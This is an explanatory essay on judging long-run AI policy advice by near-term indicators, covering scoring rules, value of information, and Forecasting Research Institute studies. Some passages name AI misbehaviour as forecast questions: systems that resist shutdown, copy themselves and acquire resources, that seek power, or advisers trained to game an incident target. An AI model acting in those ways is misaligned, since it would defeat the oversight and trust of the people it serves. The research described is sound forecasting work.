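# Near-term indicators as stand-ins for long-run strategic outcomes

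## Why long-run advice is judged by near-term indicators

Advice on AI policy often aims at results decades away. A government weighing limits on AI development, or a foundation choosing which safety research to fund, wants to know how its decision will affect the world in 2060 or 2100, but cannot wait that long to learn whether the advice was good. People who commission such advice therefore tend to judge it by something they can observe sooner, such as a test result, the number of accidents, or the passage of a law. The *long-run outcome* is the distant result that the advice aims to improve. An *intermediate indicator* is an event or quantity that people can observe within a few years and use to judge progress towards that outcome.

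Other fields also rely on intermediate indicators, sometimes with great success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial considerations*, gives the example of a chess program. It cannot calculate to the end of the game, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and rates the resulting position with a simple formula that adds up material, piece mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Economists similarly treat growth, unemployment and inequality as parts of a rough measure of social welfare. The chess formula works because players have finished a great many games and know which positions tend to win. There is no comparable record of how centuries with advanced AI turn out, and most of the difficulties with intermediate indicators stem from that.

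Suppose that in 2026 a government asks an *AI adviser* whether to license the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends actions or supplies the forecasts people use to choose them. Under the licensing scheme, developers would need official permission to start a training run above a set size. The long-run outcome is whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, but the officials plan to review the adviser's work in 2030. They have three candidate indicators: the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark (a standard test of AI capabilities), the number of serious AI incidents since 2026, and whether the legislature has enacted a binding AI safety law. With careful wording, each could be *resolvable*, meaning that different judges who applied the same written criteria on the stated date would reach the same answer. Being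 resolvable would not make an indicator relevant to whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100.

### Why the outcome itself gives no usable score

If no catastrophe occurs, a question about whether one will happen by 2100 stays open until then, long after the officials have retired and the adviser has gone out of service. If one does occur, the answer comes too late for anyone to use. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since questions that settle quickly have a debatable link to the long run, while plainly relevant ones may take decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) adds that forecasters competing for a prize have an incentive to answer no when asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because the prize would be worth little if everyone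 were already rich.

The outcome also happens only once. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, a rival puts it at 20%, and none occurs. The lower forecast gave that result a 98% chance and the higher one gave it 80%, so the observation favours the lower forecast by a factor of about 1.2, which is far too little to tell good judgement from bad. Insurers avoid this problem by counting thousands of similar cases, but somebody has to decide which cases are similar. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no such reference class is ever clearly the correct one, so the choice depends on the analyst's intuition. This hardly matters for car accidents, because a different set of past data might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. According to the essay, the choice is much fuzzier for geopolitical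 events.

It is also impossible to observe what would have happened under a different decision. If the government licenses training runs and no catastrophe follows, nobody learns whether one would have followed without the licences. Sempere points out that this particularly affects good warnings, because a high stated risk prompts people to reduce it, and the warning then looks mistaken. The forecaster could instead state the risk assuming nobody acts to reduce it, but once somebody does, that forecast can never be resolved.

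In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about long-run threats from AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

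### The record of past long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined how far a grant-making organisation should rely on forecasts of ten years or more, but he learned little from older forecasts whose dates had already passed. Many are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

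Past forecasters also rarely attached probabilities to their claims. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated at 50% confidence or badly overconfident at 90%. Few exercises allowed comparison with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so a reader cannot tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear, often because nobody had planned to check the forecasts. When one method did beat another, the study was seldom designed in a way that could show why. Muehlhauser's last doubt was that even a clean result might not apply to the questions his own organisation faced.

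Rescoring the forecasts created new problems. Muehlhauser commissioned a study that treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen. A 1978 forecast held that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Philip Tetlock's long project on expert political judgement avoided most of these defects, but when he published its results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

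The accuracy of long-range forecasting is still an open question, and such forecasts have not been shown to fail. Intermediate indicators are appealing partly because precise wording, stated probabilities, a baseline and a firm plan to check are all much easier to arrange for 2030 than for 2100.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast, in the sense that matters here, is a probability for a resolvable event. The adviser might put the chance that the legislature enacts a binding AI safety law by 2030 at 70%. To grade such statements, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, writing at the US Weather Bureau, proposed what people now call the Brier score. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the probability and the result:

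Brier score = (q − x)²

Here q is the probability that the forecaster reports, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the law passes, the adviser scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the adviser scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers count both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

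The squaring matters because it gives advisers their best expected score when they report honestly. Suppose the adviser believes 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between probability and result, an honest 70% would score 0.42 on average and a bluffed 100% only 0.30, so the adviser would do better by exaggerating. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting the probability they believe, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

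The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it is less reliable for rare events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% probability of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. If that means 2% a year, an average of 50 years pass before one strikes. Until then, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, and there is about an 82% chance that the first ten years will pass without a catastrophe. A government that chose its adviser on a ten-year record would probably choose the forecaster who said 0%.

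Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer it for catastrophic risks. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly identical Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998) but clearly different logarithmic scores (−4.6 and −6.9). A forecaster who had called the disaster impossible gets minus infinity, which later forecasts cannot offset. They also report that some scholars would penalise underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates do more harm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that forecasts should stay neutral and that policymakers should account for the asymmetry afterwards, when they set priorities. That seems right for an adviser too, because a government that receives a deliberately inflated probability cannot tell how much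 of it is based on evidence.

### From forecast to recommendation

The government asked what to do, rather than what will happen. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, separates the question "what will happen if X continues?" from "what happens if I do X?" and illustrates the difference with a delivery company. The company notices that customers with discount coupons buy more and concludes that it should hand out coupons freely, but closer analysis shows that the coupons cause only some of those customers to buy.

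Advice about actions therefore needs *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event if another event happens or somebody takes an action. In the licensing case, the adviser might put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 6% if the government does not license training runs and 5% if it does. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call the difference, here one percentage point, the policy's absolute risk mitigation. They prefer it to a proportional measure because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 does far more good than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

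Such pairs of numbers are easy to misread. Governments may license training runs mainly when AI already looks dangerous. Catastrophe could then be more common in futures with licences than in futures without them, even if every licence reduced the risk. To avoid this problem, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would ask forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately, with all else equal. They acknowledge that nobody can ever settle the resulting counterfactual claim.

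A recommendation also depends on judgments that a proper scoring rule can't assess. Somebody must decide whether one percentage point is worth the research that licensing would delay, and whether a third option, such as compulsory audits, would do better than either of the two being considered. An adviser could earn an excellent Brier score on every 2030 question, including whether the law passes, and still recommend the wrong policy because it misjudged the tradeoff or never considered audits.

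### Proposals to give strategic work to AI

These old problems of policy advice matter more now because several writers want AI systems to do much more of this work. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for improving AI's ability to understand the world, in areas such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, relative to its ability to build new technology. He reasons that new technologies may cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and that better understanding could reduce those dangers. But he notes that people who build technology usually get better feedback, because it is easier to tell that a developer has produced a powerful technology than to tell whether a forecast about the consequences of releasing it was correct.

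Finnveden expects the difficulty to grow with the time horizon. For tomorrow's news, AI systems could write, answer and resolve huge numbers of questions and learn from the results. For events one to twelve months away there would be less data, though enough to find out which kinds of reasoning tend to work. Beyond about a year he expects no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback. He proposes using the medium range to test which arguments and which ways of working with AI lead people to accurate forecasts. A hostile team would also try to make the AI subtly misleading, to see whether anyone notices. Applying the results to questions about the year 2100 would still mean assuming that they hold over that much longer period.

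*Can AI Do Strategy?* identifies the same obstacle in business. It argues that organisations will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, however deep the reasoning a task requires. Its example is algorithmic trading, where competition quickly shifted decisions to machines once they had a verified record. Performance is harder to measure in strategy because feedback is slower, causes are less clear, goals are vaguer, and a firm may never learn how a strategy it rejected would have turned out. The essay therefore calls for benchmarks, simulations and audits that give credible evidence of decision quality before years of results come in. It also suggests assessing the reasoning directly, for instance by the range of options an adviser generates or by how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If the thesis is correct, whoever chooses the indicator also influences which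 decisions are handed to AI.

### Three uses of one indicator

An indicator such as the count of serious incidents can serve as evidence, as a score or as a target, and officials in the licensing case could easily switch from one use to another without noticing.

A government can use an incident count as evidence to revise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, as long as the count tends to differ between worlds that are heading for catastrophe and worlds that are not. The count's value of information is how much it can be expected to improve the forecast. Bostrom says people should be able to see easily whether an action moves what he calls a signpost, and should have strong reason to know which direction is good. Incident counts do reasonably well on visibility, but it is less certain which direction is good because, as he observes of small catastrophes generally, a minor disaster might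 provoke safeguards that prevent a major one.

The officials can use the count to score the adviser in two ways. They might check the adviser's 2026 forecast of the count, which tests forecasting skill over four years but leaves open whether that skill extends to seventy-four. Or they might follow the advice and credit the adviser if incidents fall. That treats the effect of licensing on incidents as a guide to its effect on catastrophe, which requires something close to what statisticians call the surrogacy condition: once we know the count, knowing the licensing decision doesn't help us further predict the long-run outcome. Licensing could fail this test by pushing risky training runs abroad, where they would add nothing to the domestic count.

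When the count becomes a target, people or AI systems try to change it. Regulators promise to halve it, developers answer for their share of it, or engineers train the adviser to recommend whatever lowers it. The link between the count and catastrophe then has to hold despite every easy way of changing the count, including narrowing the definition of "serious" and using a reporting form that nobody fills in. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

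An indicator that is valid for one of these uses is not necessarily valid for the next. An honestly reported incident count might be sound evidence about risk in 2030 but a poor way to grade the adviser, since incidents depend on many things besides the licensing decision. A count that was a fair measure of past advisers, who didn't know about it, might stop being one as soon as developers trained a new adviser to lower it. The other candidate indicators have the same problem. For example, passing an AI safety law may show that a legislature takes the danger seriously, but a legislature that only wants to have passed one can enact a law with no force.

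## Choosing indicators that can be resolved and that carry information

An indicator can help officials judge an AI adviser only if people later agree on whether it occurred and the answer gives officials reason to revise what they expect in the long run. These requirements often conflict, because precise wording makes agreement easier but tends to omit the part of a concern that made it worth watching.

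### Turning a concern into a question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran into this conflict when it looked for early signs of danger from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people who knew the subject which events in the coming decades would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One interviewee described a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important part of public administration, for instance by blacklisting them. The interviewee added that it would cause significant harm and that the response would be inadequate.

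Nobody could settle that question as it stood, because judges would disagree about how many people count as many and what counts as an adequate response. The study's question writers replaced it with five events, any one of which would be enough if it happened by 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from all or a substantial part of their financial assets for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for that long.
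- AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months.
- AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to lawful parts of it, for more than 10% of a population for at least three months.
- AI systems legally restrict the housing or jobs open to more than 5% of citizens for at least a year.

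The writers gave existing cases for comparison. For example, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime, and about 2.5% of Americans of voting age cannot vote because of felony convictions.

The new wording leaves out both the significant harm and the inadequate response. Suppose a faulty AI system froze the savings of 2% of a country for thirteen months, and the government then compensated everyone and banned the system. The question would resolve yes, although the interviewee was worried about societies that fail to react. A travel ban that ministers chose and an AI system merely enforced might also count. But if AI systems shut 2% of citizens out of work, another 2% out of voting and another 2% out of travel, the question would resolve no because each figure is below its own threshold.

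McCaslin and colleagues knew about such problems. Their writers compared several versions of each question, looked for cases that would produce a misleading yes or no, and considered how much of the original idea each version kept. They also moved thresholds and dropped conditions when an event would otherwise have been nearly certain or nearly impossible, because forecasters learn little from such questions. These changes gave up some of the original meaning to make the questions more informative rather than clearer.

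Another option is to let a named person decide how a question resolves. A different interviewee wanted to know whether anyone would develop "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a term defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The final question resolves yes if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. That is easy to check, but an adviser scored on it would be forecasting Carlsmith's opinion.

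Even clear questions sometimes cannot be resolved because the evidence never appears. Forecasting platforms then annul the question, cancelling it without scoring anyone. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI systems wrote in autumn 2025 about events due by the end of that year. A human expert checked 100 of them and found that three needed annulment. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. The researchers put the annulment rate at about 4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform.

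They also had AI systems resolve the questions, with an error rate of about 5%. The automated resolver missed two of the three annulments, partly because one of its models tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. With only 100 questions checked, either rate could plausibly be as low as 1 or 2% or as high as 8 to 10%. These questions ran for three months at most. A question written in 2026 about 2030 leaves four years for a data source to close or change its definitions, so the failure rate will probably be higher.

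### A government restriction that did not count

A criterion can also work exactly as written and exclude an event that many people would think it covered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which its expert panel forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

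On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that the AI company Anthropic had already released. The directive did not restrict a release, so it did not meet the criterion and the question stayed open.

Under this wording, an adviser who had told officials to expect government limits on powerful models would get no credit for the directive. Stretching the criterion afterwards to count it would still be a mistake, because that would penalise the panel members who expected a later date for drawing a correct distinction. They had argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a model rather than whether a developer may publish it, and the directive fits that reasoning rather well.

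It would be safer to write several related questions in advance, covering restrictions on release, restrictions on access after release, and binding restrictions of any kind. The officials in the licensing case need to do the same for their third indicator. If they ask only whether the legislature enacts a binding AI safety law by 2030, an executive directive with the same practical effect will not count.

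### Measuring how much an indicator would reveal

Once judges can settle a question, officials need to know whether the answer is worth having. McCaslin and colleagues calculate an indicator's *value of information* as the amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty about the long-run outcome, using a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For an outcome with probability p, entropy in bits is:

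H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the outcome is as likely as not, and it falls towards 0 as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Let U be the long-run outcome and C the indicator, and let P(U | C) be the probability of U if C occurs. Then:

Value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

The term in square brackets is the uncertainty the forecaster expects to have left after learning whether C occurred. The result is also the forecaster's expected gain in logarithmic score on the long-run question, so the measure follows directly from a proper scoring rule.

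Raw values are hard to compare between people because a forecaster who is already almost sure about U has little uncertainty to remove. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by H(P(U)), the amount of uncertainty that learning the outcome itself would remove. The resulting percentage of the maximum is the share of the uncertainty about U that the indicator is expected to resolve.

Suppose the adviser in the licensing case thinks that a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% likely and that a serious AI incident by 2030 is 30% likely. If the incident happens, the adviser will raise the probability of catastrophe to 20%. The probability without an incident then follows, because the two cases must average out to 10%:

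P(U | not C) = (0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 5.7%

The adviser's uncertainty is now 0.469 bits. It would rise to 0.722 bits after an incident and fall to 0.316 bits without one, so its expected value would be 0.3 × 0.722 + 0.7 × 0.316 = 0.438 bits. The value of information is the current uncertainty minus this expected value, about 0.031 bits, or 6.7% of the 0.469-bit maximum.

Finding out whether the event happens therefore removes, on average, less than 7% of the uncertainty, even though the event would double the risk. There is a 70% chance that it won't happen, in which case the estimate falls only from 10% to 5.7%. If it does happen, the estimate rises to 20%, and the adviser becomes less certain than before because 20% is closer to an even chance.

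Very rare events provide little information on average, even when they would be alarming. If an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would raise the same adviser's estimate from 10% to 90%, learning whether it happened would remove only about 0.5% of the uncertainty on average. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call such events "red flags" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A government should have a plan for them, but they make poor questions for a scheduled review because the answer will almost certainly be no.

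The calculation can also give a high value to a useless indicator. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the same family of measures, proposes excluding any indicator whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome. Otherwise, "AI has already caused a catastrophe by 2030" would look extremely informative about whether AI causes one by 2100.

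The essay's treatment of inconsistent forecasts is less convincing. In its example, a forecaster puts U at 10%, then considers a related event and gives conditional estimates that imply 13%. The essay counts this shift as a sign that the event is informative. Thinking about the event did help the forecaster, but that benefit comes before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Officials choosing an indicator for 2030 need to know what they would learn from the result, so it is better to have forecasters reconcile their numbers first, as McCaslin and colleagues did.

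### The conditional trees study

A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from an estimate of the long-run outcome and branches at each intermediate event, with a revised estimate at the end of every branch. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 specialists, most of them in AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters. The long-run outcome was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewers asked for events that were at least 10% likely, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and that would greatly shift the interviewee's estimate. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

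The team turned the interviews into a set of 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated them in two rounds. They spent about a minute on each question in the first round and about 20 minutes on each in the second, which covered a much shorter list. Thirteen of the interview questions eventually received these slower ratings, including two the team added in a later survey. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, another public platform. Eleven specialists worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six people answering each.

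| Question | Due by | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
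| Developers have to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (highest-scoring platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

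*Average percentage of the maximum value of information, from McCaslin and colleagues.*

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). The interview questions also focused more on harms from AI, which made up 20% of the team's topic labels for them but only 7% of those for the platform questions. The platform questions leaned towards capabilities and investment.

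The ninefold advantage is evidence for interviewing and screening together, and much weaker evidence for interviews alone. The team had screened its own questions, using quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters, but picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. One interview question drawn at random from the low scorers, about AI systems buying goods on their own, scored only 0.02%, below most of the platform questions. Platforms also choose questions that people find interesting in themselves, and have not tried to maximise the value of information.

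One superforecaster also accounts for much of the result for the question about AI shutting people out. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said that it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which works out to 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, and three of them said that the event would not change their estimate at all. Without that one answer, the ninefold advantage for 2030 would shrink to roughly sixfold. The million-deaths question is also at the top of the table because of one strong opinion.

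McCaslin and colleagues keep such outliers because, in a group this small, one unusual answer may represent a real faction in the wider population. This is reasonable, but it means the ranking of individual questions deserves little trust. After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions differed significantly in either group. Ratings also changed between rounds. The question about deep learning revenue had a value of zero based on every respondent's figures in the one-minute round, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the slower round.

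The gap between the average interview question and the average platform question is more reliable than the ranking, but even the interview questions are not very informative. The 2030 interview questions averaged 1.2% of the maximum, so a superforecaster who learned the answer to a typical one would expect to keep almost 99% of their uncertainty about extinction.

The specialists' answers suggest that questions with later deadlines would be more informative. On average, the specialists put the probability of extinction at 17%, against 0.25% among the superforecasters. They rated the informativeness of questions due between 2040 and 2070 at 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for questions due by 2030. The difference between the periods was statistically significant (p = .043) and did not depend on any one question or person. If these specialists are right, officials who insist on a review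 in 2030 give up most of the information they could get from a review twenty or forty years later. The superforecasters saw no clear difference between the periods.

Several indicators may be more informative together than any one is alone. In a further survey, seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the questions. They would multiply their estimate by about 11 if all four dangerous events happened and cut it to about a third if none did. But two of the events had deadlines in 2050, so reviewers in 2030 would not have all four answers.

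The process also took a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews and a great deal of question writing, and the specialists were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models might take over part of the work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* offers a little evidence for this from a contest at a 2023 forecasting event. Participants rated questions without knowing who had written them, and on average they found those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, more informative than those from people in the room. The essay notes that the contest was very small.

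### Indicators that could narrow a disagreement

A government that receives conflicting advice may want to know which observations would bring its advisers closer together. *Value of discrimination* measures how much an indicator's result should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. It equals their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the result. A negative value means the result should push them further apart.

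Suppose the two advisers who put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and 20% use as their indicator whether evaluators find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030. The first adviser thinks this is 10% likely, and would raise the 2% to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it did not. The second thinks it is 60% likely, and would raise the 20% to 30% or lower it to 5%. The advisers are 18 percentage points apart now. They would be 19 points apart if evaluators found the ability, and only 4 points apart if they did not.

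To average those results, somebody has to choose a probability for the finding, and the advisers disagree about that as well. FRI uses a compromise between the two views, which comes to about 29% here. The expected gap is then 0.29 × 19 + 0.71 × 4, or about 8 points. (FRI's formal measure uses a distance between probabilities related to entropy, but the reasoning is similar.)

The gap narrows in this example because the advisers disagree about how likely the finding is by 2030. If they gave it the same probability, and the same adviser remained more worried after either result, the expected gap would stay at exactly 18 points. An indicator can therefore be very informative for both people without reducing their expected disagreement.

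Rosenberg and colleagues searched for indicators that would narrow a real disagreement of this kind. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people "concerned" about AI and 11 "skeptical" people, nine of whom were superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The long-run outcome was an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

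The groups barely converged. The median skeptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. In a final survey, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

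Participants and staff proposed about 250 indicators. The team collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and in-depth forecasts of about an hour on four. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

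This question worked better than others because it could inform both groups. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Most questions were useful to only one group. The concerned group tended to find questions about research on aligning AI with human intentions most informative, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and displays of harmful power-seeking. Progress on many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak indicators, although they get far more public attention.

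Another highly informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative mainly because participants would assume their peers had learned something important. The answer may be a fair summary of the evidence, but it would be a poor way to score an adviser, who could then succeed by predicting or influencing opinion.

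Better indicators may exist despite the poor results. The team may have missed them, and it did not ask how people would respond to several surprising events at once. Mathematics also limits how far the skeptics could expect their estimates to rise. Somebody who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would account for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute observes in its summary of the project that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would greatly reduce the gap, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed.

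Resolution criteria caused trouble here too. If the question is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a minor episode that meets the criteria in a way that Rosenberg and colleagues call "only technically true". Their conditional forecasts then differ partly because they have different events in mind. Loose wording can therefore make an indicator look uninformative to one side even when both would react strongly to a serious incident.

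### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

Ordinary capability questions did badly in the collaboration, but a much larger change in AI would clearly affect what experts expect. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

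| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of total catastrophic risk to AI. The share attributed to AI was roughly 30% if progress is slow.

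If these two accounts were the only possibilities and were equally likely, learning which one was true would remove about 7% of the uncertainty, measured as entropy, about a catastrophe by 2100, despite the fivefold difference between them. That would still be several times the average for the 2030 questions in the conditional trees study. To use this indicator, however, officials would need judges to agree in 2030 on whether AI matched the best humans at nearly everything, which is much harder to settle than a benchmark score. The figures also describe how risk varies with AI progress, not what a policy that slowed AI would achieve.

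Officials could look for a simpler measurement that separates slow from rapid AI progress, but its distributions in the two cases may overlap. In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. The panel's median expert predicted $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Officials would learn very little about which kind of progress they had seen from a reported figure of $58 billion, which is halfway between those medians.

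A severe incident might be a more useful indicator. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event did happen by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these forecasts imply a roughly 15% chance by 2031, which is high enough for the outcome to be informative. The indicator's value would still depend on how much the event changed people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, and some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on that scale occurred.

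### Predictions about one's own future beliefs

All these values come from forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own minds. If a forecaster says that an event would raise the risk of extinction tenfold, the formula gives the event a high value whether or not it is actually connected to extinction. Forecasters who shared a mistaken theory could all agree on which indicators to watch, even if every one of those indicators was irrelevant.

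There is little evidence that people are good at this kind of prediction. McCaslin and colleagues say it is unknown whether conditional forecasts are accurate, and their superforecasters often began with impossible numbers, some of which implied that extinction and the indicator together were more likely than extinction alone. People who knew the specialists well could not reliably predict their ratings either. When colleagues stood in for the specialists, they ranked the 2030 questions in almost the reverse order of the specialists' later scores.

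The superforecasters' estimates also changed for reasons outside the tree. Between July 2023 and early 2024, their average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, although none of the tree's questions was due to resolve before 2030. The average rose because one person went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. These changes may have come from events in those months or from working through sixteen combinations. The rise in the average was larger than the average change the superforecasters had predicted for most of the individual indicators.

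Some of these predictions will become testable in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to the participants once the first questions have resolved, asking for new estimates of extinction risk, and comparing them with the conditional forecasts. If someone said that an event would triple their estimate, but it happened and their estimate did not change, they overestimated how informative the event would be to them. Participants will have learned many other things by then, which will make the comparison harder to interpret. It would help to ask them shortly before and after an indicator resolves, and to ask whether the event that met the criteria was the kind they had imagined.

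The resolutions will also show who forecast the indicators more accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute says that most questions from the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030. It leaves open how much to trust a group about 2100 because it was right about AI in 2030, which depends on whether people who forecast near-term outcomes accurately also do so for distant ones. A new survey can show whether people changed their minds as they had predicted, but nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether the new estimates are closer to the truth than the old ones.

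## When an indicator captures the effect of a decision

An indicator with a high value of information helps people forecast the long-run outcome. To grade a decision by that indicator, officials also need the outcome to change when the decision changes the indicator. For example, serious AI incidents might be much more common in worlds heading for catastrophe because careless developers cause both the incidents and the danger. A policy that prevented incidents without making developers more careful would then lower the number of incidents but not the risk of catastrophe. Assuming that a better indicator means a better outcome can go badly wrong, as doctors learned from a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s.

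### The heart-drug trial

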